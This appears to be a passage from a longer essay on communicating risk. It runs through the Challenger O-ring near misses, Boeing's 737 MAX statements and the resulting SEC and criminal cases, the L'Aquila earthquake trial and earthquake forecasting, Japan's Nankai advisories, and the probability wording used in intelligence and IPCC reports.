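By 1986 these seals had been damaged on seven of 24 flights, or 29%. If management's estimate of the risk of disaster was right, such damage would lead to the loss of a Shuttle no more than about once in 29,000 cases. Managers could justify believing that only if they understood very well how the rings eroded, and the 0.171 inches had shown that they didn't.

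### Near misses as proof of strength

Managers drew the opposite lesson from the damage, and their reasoning was not absurd. Each time a burned ring held, they learned that a burned ring could hold. But this evidence is weaker than it feels. Suppose gas damages the rings on k flights out of n and no Shuttle is lost. By the rule of three, the chance that damage turns into disaster is below about 3/k. Since damage occurs on k/n of flights, the limit on the risk per flight is

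k/n × 3/k = 3/n,

which is what the clean record had already shown. The near misses are some of the same successful flights, counted a second time. Deliberate tests can add real evidence of strength, as when Thiokol cut rings to find out how much they could lose, provided that the conditions match those in flight.

People can argue about what any near miss means, and those who want to launch will usually find an argument. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand settles the interpretation. NASA could have announced in 1984 that if any O-ring eroded by more than 0.090 inches, it would ground the fleet until a new joint passed its tests. That rule would have grounded the fleet in June 1985. Thiokol's own maximum was already 0.090 inches, but NASA had not committed to grounding the fleet if a ring exceeded it.

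Who can waive the threshold also matters. Mulloy both imposed the launch constraint and waived it, and senior officials apparently never knew about it. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch.

If engineers set a threshold before they understand the hardware, they may ground a fleet over harmless wear. A threshold also gives people a reason not to record what they find, which affects counts of AI incidents too. Marshall's problem-tracking system had no entry for the O-ring erosion found in 1981. A 1980 Marshall rule, which the Rogers Commission quotes, made any open problem with such a critical part a launch constraint until engineers had resolved it or had good reason to think it would not occur on the coming flight. The omission may have been an oversight, but an entry would have put the next launch in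 question.

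## Boeing's statements between the two 737 MAX crashes

The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know the recent history of its seals, but Boeing's senior executives were better informed about the 737 MAX, the company's best-selling airliner. Within about three weeks of the plane's first fatal crash, they knew that Boeing's safety board had found a dangerous fault in the flight-control software. Yet on 27 November 2018 Boeing assured the public that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Another MAX crashed less than four months later, bringing the number of people killed in the two crashes to 346.

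The MAX updated an older 737, and design changes made its nose tend to pitch up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals, so most pilots had never heard of it.

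### The November press release

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. On 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin telling pilots to follow an existing checklist and switch off the motor that adjusts the tail if faulty sensor data kept forcing the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, followed with an emergency order. Neither document named MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote that report after an 18-month investigation. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information.

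According to Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022), a law firm's summary of the later findings, Boeing's safety board decided that month that repeated MCAS activation was an "airplane safety issue". The board reasoned that crews would be very busy and might have little time before they lost the aircraft. Boeing's engineers concluded that the company should redesign MCAS but that airlines could keep flying the MAX in the meantime. The FAA agreed, though it wanted the redesign much sooner. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, heard about the board's conclusions in mid-November.

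By 20 November Boeing's share price had fallen more than 11%. Muilenburg complained in an email that the company was "playing defense" and needed to start "playing some offense". His staff were already drafting a press release, and some drafts mentioned that Boeing was working with the FAA on a software update for MCAS. After reading a draft of the official Indonesian report on the crash, Muilenburg asked for some of its facts to be added to the release and suggested removing the mention of the update. In the final version Boeing highlighted evidence of pilot error and poor maintenance, assured the public that the plane was safe, and did not mention MCAS.

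On the day of the release, Boeing officials met the union that represents American Airlines pilots. They told the union about planned changes to MCAS, which Boeing left out of the statement it addressed to passengers and investors. One official predicted that the fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". That prediction was the easiest of Boeing's claims that day to check, and anyone at the meeting could have seen by mid-January that it was wrong.

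The assurance was harder to check because "as safe as any airplane" could refer to many measures, such as the rate of fatal crashes. By the time regulators grounded the MAX, it had had about two fatal crashes per million flights, compared with one per ten million for the previous 737, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, which reproduces a Wall Street Journal report. Those figures imply about a million MAX flights. In that many flights, an aircraft as safe as the older model would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of two or more fatal crashes, but nearly a 10% chance of at least one, so the Lion Air crash alone could not refute the claim. The safety board's finding of a fault in a system that the previous model did not have was better evidence.

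### What the FAA's estimate meant

On 3 December 2018 the FAA completed a risk analysis of the MAX. Assuming that pilots had its emergency order but that nobody fixed MCAS, the FAA estimated that an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. The House committee gives the fleet's expected life as 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. The Wall Street Journal revealed parts of the analysis in July 2019, according to ProgramBusiness, and the committee released a copy that December, as FlightGlobal reported.

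The FAA did not intend to leave the fault in place for decades. It expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so the figure that mattered for its decision was the chance of a crash before then. A rough calculation, using the shorter lifetime, starts with the yearly risk per aircraft:

15.4 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.0001.

If about 400 aircraft were in service on average during the eight months to July, the chance of another crash in that time was

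400 × 8/12 × 0.0001 ≈ 3%.

With the 45-year lifetime, the chance of another fatal crash before July is about 2%. This is much less alarming than "15 more crashes" and makes the FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying easier to understand. An honest public statement at the time might have been: "We think there is a 2–3% chance that this fault will cause another fatal crash before July, and here is how we worked that out."

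Publishing the calculation would have shown how much the risk depended on the pilots. FAA staff had assumed that only one in 100 would respond wrongly when MCAS misfired. If the true share was one in ten, the chance of a crash before July was about 17–25%. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the four seconds FAA guidance allows, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about this test. By the time of the Lion Air crash, two crews had faced the fault, both on the same aircraft. The first landed safely, and the second crashed the next day. The FAA could reply that neither crew had seen the emergency order. Even so, a pilots' union that had seen the one-in-100 figure would probably have challenged it.

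FAA officials gave several reasons for not grounding the MAX. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told committee staff that "pilots are part of the system" and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. An FAA representative quoted in the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'* acknowledged that there had clearly been an unsafe condition, but said that analyses of this kind often overstate the danger. The FAA had certified the aircraft only the year before, and grounding the MAX would have meant admitting that the agency had missed something serious.

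The FAA relied largely on Boeing for what it knew about the MAX. The agency delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees, who are supposed to represent the FAA's interests. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure. According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the MAX had not heard about changes to its flight-control system, although FAA staff involved in flight tests had. The FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019, nearly two years after approving the aircraft.

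On 14 February 2019 Bahrami and his colleagues briefed two senior members of the House committee and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". A 2–3% risk is consistent with expecting no second crash, but the legislators did not hear about the analysis. Bahrami later said he was not familiar with its details.

### After the Ethiopian Airlines crash

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAXs since the Lion Air crash. Within two days China, Britain, France and many other countries had grounded the MAX because the two crashes looked alike. The FAA waited for evidence of a common cause. On the evening of 12 March its acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's data provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded it the next afternoon, after Boeing showed officials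 that the two aircraft had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage was in a position that allowed MCAS to operate.

Muilenburg told analysts in April that there was "no surprise or gap or unknown here" that had slipped through certification. He also said Boeing had confirmed that it "followed exactly the steps" that consistently produce safe aircraft. By then Boeing's lawyers had shown him an old electronic chat in which an employee wrote about having misled the regulator, and he had found it "concerning". An internal review had also found gaps in the paperwork, including the lack of a recorded reason for leaving MCAS out of the manuals.

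Muilenburg had a partial defence, because the same internal review had concluded that Boeing complied with the FAA's rules, and a draft FAA report from February 2019 had also found no violations. Like the Swiss authorities' statement about Credit Suisse, his claim was about compliance, which listeners could easily mistake for safety. The House committee argued instead that if an aircraft that crashed twice in five months had met the rules, the rules needed to change.

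### The securities case

In September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Boeing and Muilenburg with making materially misleading statements, meaning statements that misled reasonable investors on a point that mattered to their decisions. The SEC (2022) objected to the November assurance and both of Muilenburg's April claims. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

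The SEC relied on Sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 17(a)(2) forbids sellers of securities from obtaining money through an untrue statement of a material fact, or by leaving out a material fact when the omission makes their statements misleading. Section 17(a)(3) forbids business practices that deceive buyers. These rules applied to Boeing because it sold bonds several times in 2019 without correcting its earlier statements.

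The SEC needed to show only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, so it did not have to prove that Muilenburg privately thought the MAX was unsafe. Prosecutors in the Bear Stearns case had needed to prove what the defendants privately believed, and they failed. The SEC could instead compare a dated press release with an earlier internal finding. No court tested its argument, because both parties settled.

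Earlier drafts of Boeing's November assurance included a sentence about the software update. If Boeing had kept it, investors would have known that the company was redesigning MCAS, and the SEC would have had a much weaker case.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors brought a separate case about what Boeing had told the FAA years before the crashes. Boeing wanted the regulator to accept a short computer course, instead of simulator training, for pilots moving to the MAX, and had guaranteed this to some customers. Two Boeing technical employees told the FAA that MCAS would operate only at high speeds that airline pilots were unlikely to encounter. Boeing then extended MCAS to ordinary speeds. When one of the two employees discovered this, he wrote in a chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A false statement made unknowingly is not a lie, but according to the SEC,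 the two employees then failed to correct it and reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from its report.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal fine. Most of the rest compensated airlines, and $500 million went to victims' relatives. Prosecutors promised to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met the terms. They also charged one of the technical employees, Mark Forkner, with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

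The case against the company lasted much longer. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and that May the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in return for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The judge disagreed with the department's decision but dismissed the charge that November at the government's request (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

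### What penalties after the event can do

The SEC's penalty was small for a company of Boeing's size. Boeing took in nearly $17 billion in the second quarter of 2022, according to the Dallas Express, about $187 million a day, so the $200 million penalty was slightly more than one day's revenue. The $2.5 billion criminal settlement was about two weeks' revenue. Boeing's shares had risen 4.8% after the November release, when the company was worth about $180 billion. The American stock market rose more than 2% the next day, so the release can't explain all of Boeing's gain. A 1% rise would still have been worth $1.8 billion to shareholders, nine times the penalty.

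A larger fine might not have changed the November release. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, so its executives already had a strong financial reason to prevent another crash, but they presumably thought one was very unlikely. In the simple model of a speaker who reassures when C > pB, raising the penalty B has little effect on someone who believes that p, the probability of an accident, is close to zero. A penalty for the misleading statement itself, whether or not an accident follows, would avoid this problem. But investigators might never have looked at Boeing's drafts and emails if a second aircraft had not crashed.

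Shareholders bore most of the cost. Muilenburg's $1 million was 0.5% of the combined penalty, and he had left Boeing in 2019 with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. Boeing's directors settled a shareholder suit over their neglect of safety for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The SEC set its penalties aside for investors who had lost money, so Boeing's shareholders in 2022 were in effect compensating people who had bought its securities earlier, though some investors were in both groups. In March 2026, more than seven years after the press release, the SEC ordered that $218.2 million be paid to the investors who had lost money (*Order Directing Disbursement of Fair Fund*, 2026).

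Passengers' families had to rely on other cases. In August 2026, the widow of a passenger on the Ethiopian Airlines flight heard Boeing accept full responsibility for that crash in open court, according to *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026).

Investors have had less success with claims over the panel blowout. They accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safe aircraft, but an appeals court ruled in July that they could not sue as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). The court found that the investors and the lower court had not met the standards for a class action, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*. It did not decide whether Boeing's statements were true. But few small shareholders can afford to sue alone, so such rulings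 reduce what a company can expect to pay for a misleading statement. In August a Delaware court dismissed a separate suit against Boeing's directors and officers over the blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

Penalties for misleading statements also give companies a reason to say less. If Boeing had published only its condolences in November 2018, the SEC would probably have had no case over that release, and the public would have known no more about MCAS. The Supreme Court made silence safer in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), holding under a closely related rule that investors cannot sue over an omission that does not make any statement misleading. A company's lawyers could reasonably respond to the Boeing case by deleting every sentence about safety. The public would need a disclosure requirement to learn about a fault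 like the one in MCAS before an accident.

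## The L'Aquila earthquake and public earthquake probabilities

On 6 April 2009, a magnitude-6.3 earthquake killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila. Six days earlier, a civil protection official had told people that a series of tremors posed no danger, and he later received a prison sentence. He and the six scientists tried with him were not charged with failing to predict the earthquake, although the trial became famous as a prosecution for doing so. The disaster led seismologists to recommend that governments regularly publish the chance of a large earthquake, even when it is very small.

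### The week before the earthquake

Earthquakes had largely destroyed L'Aquila in 1461 and 1703. Small tremors began again in October 2008. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) gives the prosecutor's count of 69 tremors in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March. Seismologists call a cluster like this, in which no single shock stands out, a swarm.

Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from radon levels, which he measured with homemade detectors. Nobody has shown that the method works, and at least two of his predictions were false alarms. On 30 March, Giuliani says, officials cited him for spreading alarm and forbade him to make public statements. That afternoon a magnitude-4.1 tremor, the strongest so far, shook the city, and the mayor closed a primary school to check it for damage.

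Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, then sent the government's Major Risks Commission to L'Aquila. This panel of experts normally met in Rome behind closed doors. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) quotes a wiretap in which Bertolaso told a local official that the meeting would be "more of a media operation" and that "we want to reassure the public". Bertolaso also said the experts would tell people that a hundred magnitude-4 tremors were better than silence, because they released energy and so prevented a damaging earthquake.

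Small tremors release too little energy for this idea to work. Each additional unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so one magnitude-6.3 earthquake releases about as much as 2,800 magnitude-4 tremors. A hundred magnitude-4 tremors would release less than 4% of that energy, and the swarm had produced only one. Tremors also tend to set off other tremors, occasionally larger ones, so a swarm makes a big earthquake more likely.

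### The minutes and the broadcast

The experts met for about an hour on the evening of 31 March. Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy and a hydraulic engineer, had already given a television interview that day.

| | Experts, according to the minutes | De Bernardinis, to journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large earthquake | One like that of 1703 is unlikely soon, but "the possibility cannot be totally excluded" | "No danger" |
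| Meaning of the tremors | No reason to consider them a precursor of a strong earthquake | Favourable, because they continuously discharge energy |

De Bernardinis attributed the discharge idea to "the scientific community". When a journalist suggested that everyone should have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. His lawyer later said the wine remark was a joke and that De Bernardinis had only repeated what scientists had told him. Two of the experts, Giulio Selvaggi and Claudio Eva, told prosecutors they strongly disagreed with the discharge idea.

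The minutes are more careful than the broadcast, but a reader of the Italian text published by the news site Blitz Quotidiano could still conclude that the swarm had not changed the danger at all. In that text, the experts saw no reason to call a series of small tremors a "precursor" of a strong event. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011) quotes an English version with the phrase "sure precursor". With "sure" included, the claim is correct, since most swarms fade away.

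The minutes are also imperfect evidence of what the experts said. Enzo Boschi, then head of the national geophysics institute, says nobody wrote them until after the earthquake. The commission did not issue its usual written statement, so the public had only the interviews and a press conference, which Boschi says he did not know about until he was back in Rome. He also complained that the meeting had not discussed "even minimally" what anyone should do.

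### Whether people stayed indoors because of it

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude-3.9 tremor shook L'Aquila. Many families there traditionally spent the night outside after a tremor. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, had done so as a boy, but that night he remembered the official assurances and persuaded his wife and nine-year-old daughter to stay inside. Both died when the building collapsed.

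Maurizio Cora's family went to the castle grounds after the tremor of 30 March. He told prosecutors that after another tremor on 5 April they discussed the matter "rationally", recalled the assurances and stayed at home, where his wife and two daughters died. His account is stronger evidence than most because the same family reacted differently to two similar tremors six days apart, and the reassurance came between them. But one tremor came in the afternoon and the other late at night, and grief may have affected how he remembered the decision.

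The trial judge found that the reassurance had contributed to the deaths of at least 29 people who would normally have left their homes, according to Columbia Law School's *Italian Scientists’ Convictions for Not Predicting Earthquake Reversed* (2014). The appeal judges also accepted that it had kept some victims indoors. Bereaved families' testimony can't show how many other residents changed their behaviour, but the trial judge's finding is easier to believe than a claim about the whole city because it concerns fewer than one in ten of the dead.

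### What the courts treated as wrongful

The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, told Hall, "I know they can't predict earthquakes." He charged the seven men with manslaughter, arguing that the law required them to assess the risk properly and tell people about it, and that they had not. He thought this duty covered the city's buildings as well as its geology. Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, had directed a 1999 survey that found more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila at medium to high risk of collapse in a major earthquake.

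In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven defendants and sentenced each to six years. He called their analysis "superficial, approximate and generic" and held that it had persuaded people they were safe indoors.

An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. According to *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015), the judges found the legal duties too vague to support a conviction and thought the trial court should have judged the scientists by the science of the time. They blamed only De Bernardinis for the reassurance, citing "negligence and imprudence" in his interview.

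The judges were also wrong to say that there had been no reason in 2009 to think the swarm had increased the risk, and that scientists had begun to take such triggering seriously only afterwards. A 1988 study of three other Italian areas, by the engineer Giuseppe Grandori and colleagues, had found that a medium-sized shock in a swarm was followed by a major earthquake within days about 2% of the time. Francesco Mulargia, a seismologist who served on the Major Risks Commission after the disaster, told Cartlidge that 99 swarms in 100 do not lead to a major earthquake but that a swarm is "still an important warning sign". The acquittals could still be right, because the law was vague regardless of the seismology.

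Italy's highest court upheld both parts of the ruling on 20 November 2015. *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that the appeals prosecutor asked in that hearing why no expert had jumped up to call the discharge idea nonsense. A second prosecutor, who advised the court, replied that the experts' message had been neutral and should have made De Bernardinis more cautious. Bertolaso stood trial separately over the telephone call and was acquitted in 2016.

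The remaining conviction was therefore for a careless public reassurance that contradicted the science. As in the American securities case against Boeing, nobody had to prove that the speaker had lied.

### Honesty or silence

More than 5,000 scientists signed a letter protesting the charges. Boschi said he used to answer journalists' questions but no longer would: "Scientists have to shut up." Selvaggi feared that researchers would face prosecution for how officials or reporters simplified their work.

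Vittorini insisted that the case was not "a trial against science" and said that families had wanted enough information to decide for themselves. John Mutter, a seismologist at Columbia University, refused to sign the letter. He thought the men should not go to jail but deserved a fine or censure for failing to remind people of basic precautions. The American seismologist Lucy Jones told Physics World that convicting only the official seemed appropriate.

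The final ruling gives scientists some encouragement to be honest, since the courts punished the man who had said "no danger" and cleared Boschi, who had said that a large earthquake could not be excluded. But Boschi first spent five years under investigation or on trial, and a scientist who had declined to attend the meeting would have avoided this.

The convictions seem to have made officials quicker to raise the alarm. In early 2013 people in the Garfagnana, a valley in Tuscany, spent a night in cars and school shelters after an official alert, but no earthquake followed. The BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* reports that Franco Gabrielli, Bertolaso's successor, called such alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". Officials also face a legal risk when they raise the alarm. In 1985 prosecutors investigated an earlier head of civil protection for causing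 panic when he evacuated villages in the same part of Tuscany.

An official who has to choose between "danger" and "no danger" can nearly always be accused of either raising a false alarm or failing to warn people. Jordan thinks Giuliani's predictions trapped the authorities into answering a yes-or-no question, when they could have said that the chance was higher than usual but still small.

### How a clustering model produces a probability

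Soon after the earthquake, the Italian government asked ten seismologists from nine countries, chaired by Jordan, what it should do. In their full 2011 report, Jordan and colleagues distinguished a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or won't happen, from a forecast, which gives a probability. They found no reliable way to predict large earthquakes. They recommended operational earthquake forecasting, in which an official body continually updates the probabilities and publishes them in quiet times as well as in crises.

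The usual models rest on three regularities. Stronger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks, the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in proportion to the time elapsed, and earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. In the Epidemic Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model, every tremor can trigger others, which trigger more in turn. In simplified form, the number of tremors to expect tomorrow is

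background rate + the sum, over all past tremors, of K × 10^(αm) / t,

where m is a past tremor's magnitude, t is the number of days since it happened, and K and α are constants that seismologists estimate from earlier records.

A hypothetical town sits at the centre of a square 10 kilometres on each side. In quiet times the square averages one tremor of magnitude 2.5 or more every 100 days, or 0.01 a day. During a swarm, a magnitude-4 tremor yesterday adds 0.50 to the number of such tremors expected tomorrow, another of the same size five days ago adds 0.10, and many smaller ones add 0.39. With the background rate, the total is 1.00, which is 100 times the usual figure.

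Only a small share of these tremors will be large. The share that reach magnitude 6 is

10^−(6 − 2.5) ≈ 1 in 3,160.

The chance of a magnitude-6 earthquake in the square tomorrow is about 0.03%, up from 0.0003%. Even if the swarm continued at this rate for a week, the chance over that week would be only 0.2%.

Jordan and colleagues report calculations, made after the L'Aquila earthquake, of how likely such an earthquake had been beforehand. The chance had risen about 100-fold in the roughly 100 square kilometres around the tremors, but was still far below 1% a day. Over 3,600 square kilometres it had risen only 5- to 25-fold, because most of that area was quiet. A forecast therefore has to specify its area as well as its magnitude and period.

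The figure is also very uncertain. A method based on how often past tremors turned out to be foreshocks gave 0.8% over three days, eight to ten times the ETAS result, and Grandori's estimate was 2%. An honest forecast at the end of March might have been "somewhere between one chance in a thousand and one in fifty over the next few days".

Scientists in California issued a similar forecast in March 2009, after a magnitude-4.8 tremor struck near the southern end of the San Andreas Fault on the 24th. Within hours, the state's earthquake advisory council put the chance of a major earthquake on the fault at 1 to 5% over the next several days, according to Jordan and Jones (2010), in an essay also titled *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*. No major earthquake followed. The council used alert levels agreed in 1991, with thresholds at probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 25% over three days. Official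 denials tend to reinforce a common rumour that seismologists know an earthquake is coming and are hiding it to prevent panic. Jordan and Jones write that publishing forecasts frequently helps to counter this rumour.

### What to do about one chance in a thousand

When the chance of an earthquake is 0.1%, a precaution is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent if an earthquake struck is more than a thousand times what the precaution costs.

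L'Aquila had about 70,000 residents, so the earthquake killed roughly one in 230. If the chance of such an earthquake in the next three days was 0.1% at the end of March, an average resident would have had about one chance in 230,000 of dying in it, and few people would leave home for that. But if someone in a crumbling stone house had one chance in ten of dying in a strong earthquake, their risk was one in 10,000, and a night in the car after a sharp tremor would look sensible. The local custom was an easy precaution that suited a small risk, and the reassurance persuaded some people to give it up.

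Officials could have advised people in weak buildings to keep to the custom, and everyone else to check their exits and secure heavy furniture. Azarbakht and Douglas (2022), in *Decision support system for community earthquake drills*, propose holding drills when the chance of an earthquake rises. Evacuating a city is much harder to justify, and Gulia, Tormann and colleagues, in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b-values*, note that earlier cost-benefit studies found the probabilities too low. They argue that the share of larger tremors had also grown before the L'Aquila earthquake, which would have raised the probability another fiftyfold and justified an evacuation. But they did this analysis knowing how the swarm had ended, and the signal would be useful only if it seldom appeared in swarms that fade without a large earthquake.

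Jordan concludes that scientists should estimate the hazard and leave officials to weigh the costs and decide what to advise. Then nobody can present a decision to calm the public as a scientific finding, as De Bernardinis did. Picuti, however, thought Italian law required the experts to consider the buildings too. In *Changing the Paradigm for Risk Communication*, Donovan, Borie and Blackburn doubt that the two jobs can be fully separated, because officials and residents reinterpret scientific advice as they pass it on. L'Aquila supports both sides to some extent. An official distorted the science, but the experts also left the meeting without anyone having agreed to tell residents what to do. Jordan and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand which probabilities should lead to which actions.

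### Testing the forecasts

Days without a magnitude-6 earthquake are very weak evidence against a forecast of 0.03% a day. By the rule of three, ruling out that forecast would take about 10,000 such days. But the model in the example also implies one tremor of magnitude 2.5 or more a day, which a few weeks of records can refute. Small tremors therefore serve as precursor events for testing the forecast, as damage to the booster seals could have done for NASA.

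Seismologists can easily adjust a model until it fits past earthquakes, so the important tests use only earthquakes that occur after they submit it. An international project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, runs these prospective tests. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (Zechar, Marzocchi and Wiemer, 2010) describes the Italian experiment, which began in August 2009. Researchers sent 18 long-term forecasts to a testing centre in Zurich, so they could not revise them later. The testers calculate how probable each model made the earthquakes that happened. They also compare the number of earthquakes with the number forecast. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) points out that because earthquakes come in bursts, a model should give the range of likely counts and not only an average.

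Clustering models have done fairly well. The day after the L'Aquila earthquake, Italy's geophysics institute began issuing 24-hour aftershock forecasts, and later tests found that they had tracked the sequence reliably. Prospective tests in California also confirmed that such models can raise their probability estimates to 10 to 100 times the long-run average in the right places. Other ideas have failed, including the popular theory that a long-quiet stretch of fault is due for a large earthquake, which did not pass a prospective test around the Pacific.

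Even a well-tested clustering model will miss most large earthquakes. Only six of the 26 major Italian earthquakes in a 60-year period had a moderate foreshock nearby in the preceding three days. Before the other 20, a clustering model would probably have shown little or no increase in earthquake probability, and people's safety would have depended on strong buildings.

### Japan's advisories

On 8 August 2024 a magnitude-7.1 earthquake struck off the island of Kyushu, at the western end of the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone that has repeatedly produced earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more. That evening the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first "megaquake advisory" under a system introduced in 2019. The agency said that a huge earthquake was more likely than usual but would not necessarily occur.

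Officials explained that the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within a week was about one in several hundred, compared with one in 1,000 in a normal week. The estimate came from a simple worldwide count. Of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, six (0.4%) were followed within seven days by a nearby earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. The chance had increased only a few-fold, compared with perhaps 100-fold at L'Aquila, but it had started from a much higher level.

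The government asked people to check their emergency supplies and escape routes and otherwise carry on as normal. But shoppers bought up water and rice, railways slowed some trains, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia. The resort of Shirahama closed its beaches at the height of the summer holidays and estimated its losses at about ¥500 million. The advisory ended after a week without a large earthquake.

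Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo and a long-standing critic of earthquake prediction, told the BBC that the advisory had almost nothing to do with science, since nobody can tell in advance whether an earthquake is a foreshock. But the advisory relied only on how often a larger earthquake follows, which can be counted without identifying foreshocks in advance. A better criticism is that "relatively more likely" gave people little help in deciding how much to do. Some towns closed their beaches and others kept them open, and the government later revised its guidance to make the expected response clearer.

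The cost looks more reasonable when compared with the potential death toll. The government estimates that a Nankai earthquake would kill about 300,000 people in the worst case. Multiplying that by the additional 0.3% chance gives 900 expected deaths in one week, so precautions that prevented only 1% of them would save an average of nine lives per advisory. The true figure is probably lower because this calculation uses the worst case.

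In January 2025, after another earthquake off Kyushu, the agency consulted its experts, who found it too small for an advisory. In December 2025, after a magnitude-7.5 earthquake off Aomori in the north, the agency issued its first advisory under a similar system for that coast. Officials put the chance of a magnitude-8 earthquake within a week at about 1%, and again none came. The two advisories together implied only about a 1.4% chance of a magnitude-8 earthquake, so the absence of one is almost no evidence about whether the figures were accurate. Seismologists can test the figures much faster by adding each new large earthquake worldwide to the count.

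## Probability words in intelligence and climate reports

American intelligence officials found in 1951 that people can agree on a phrase like the Japanese agency's "relatively more likely" and still understand it differently.

In March 1951, an official estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that produced the estimate, what odds the board had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). One had meant 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between. No attack came in 1951, but one outcome couldn't show whose odds were right.

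Ten years later, the US military chiefs privately gave the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success, but told President John F. Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The general who wrote the report had expected readers to take the phrase to mean "not too good".

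Kent suspected that writers liked such phrases because they sound definite while relieving the writer of responsibility. He and his colleague Max Foster drew up a table of five phrases, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They reserved "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", accused him of giving language bogus precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. A survey by David Wark, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that people broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed about many other expressions. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printing percentages in two of its main report series, according to a history published by the CIA.

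### Two official scales

American intelligence agencies now have an official scale much like Kent's. It appears in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has its own scale. The version below comes from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

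| US intelligence | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
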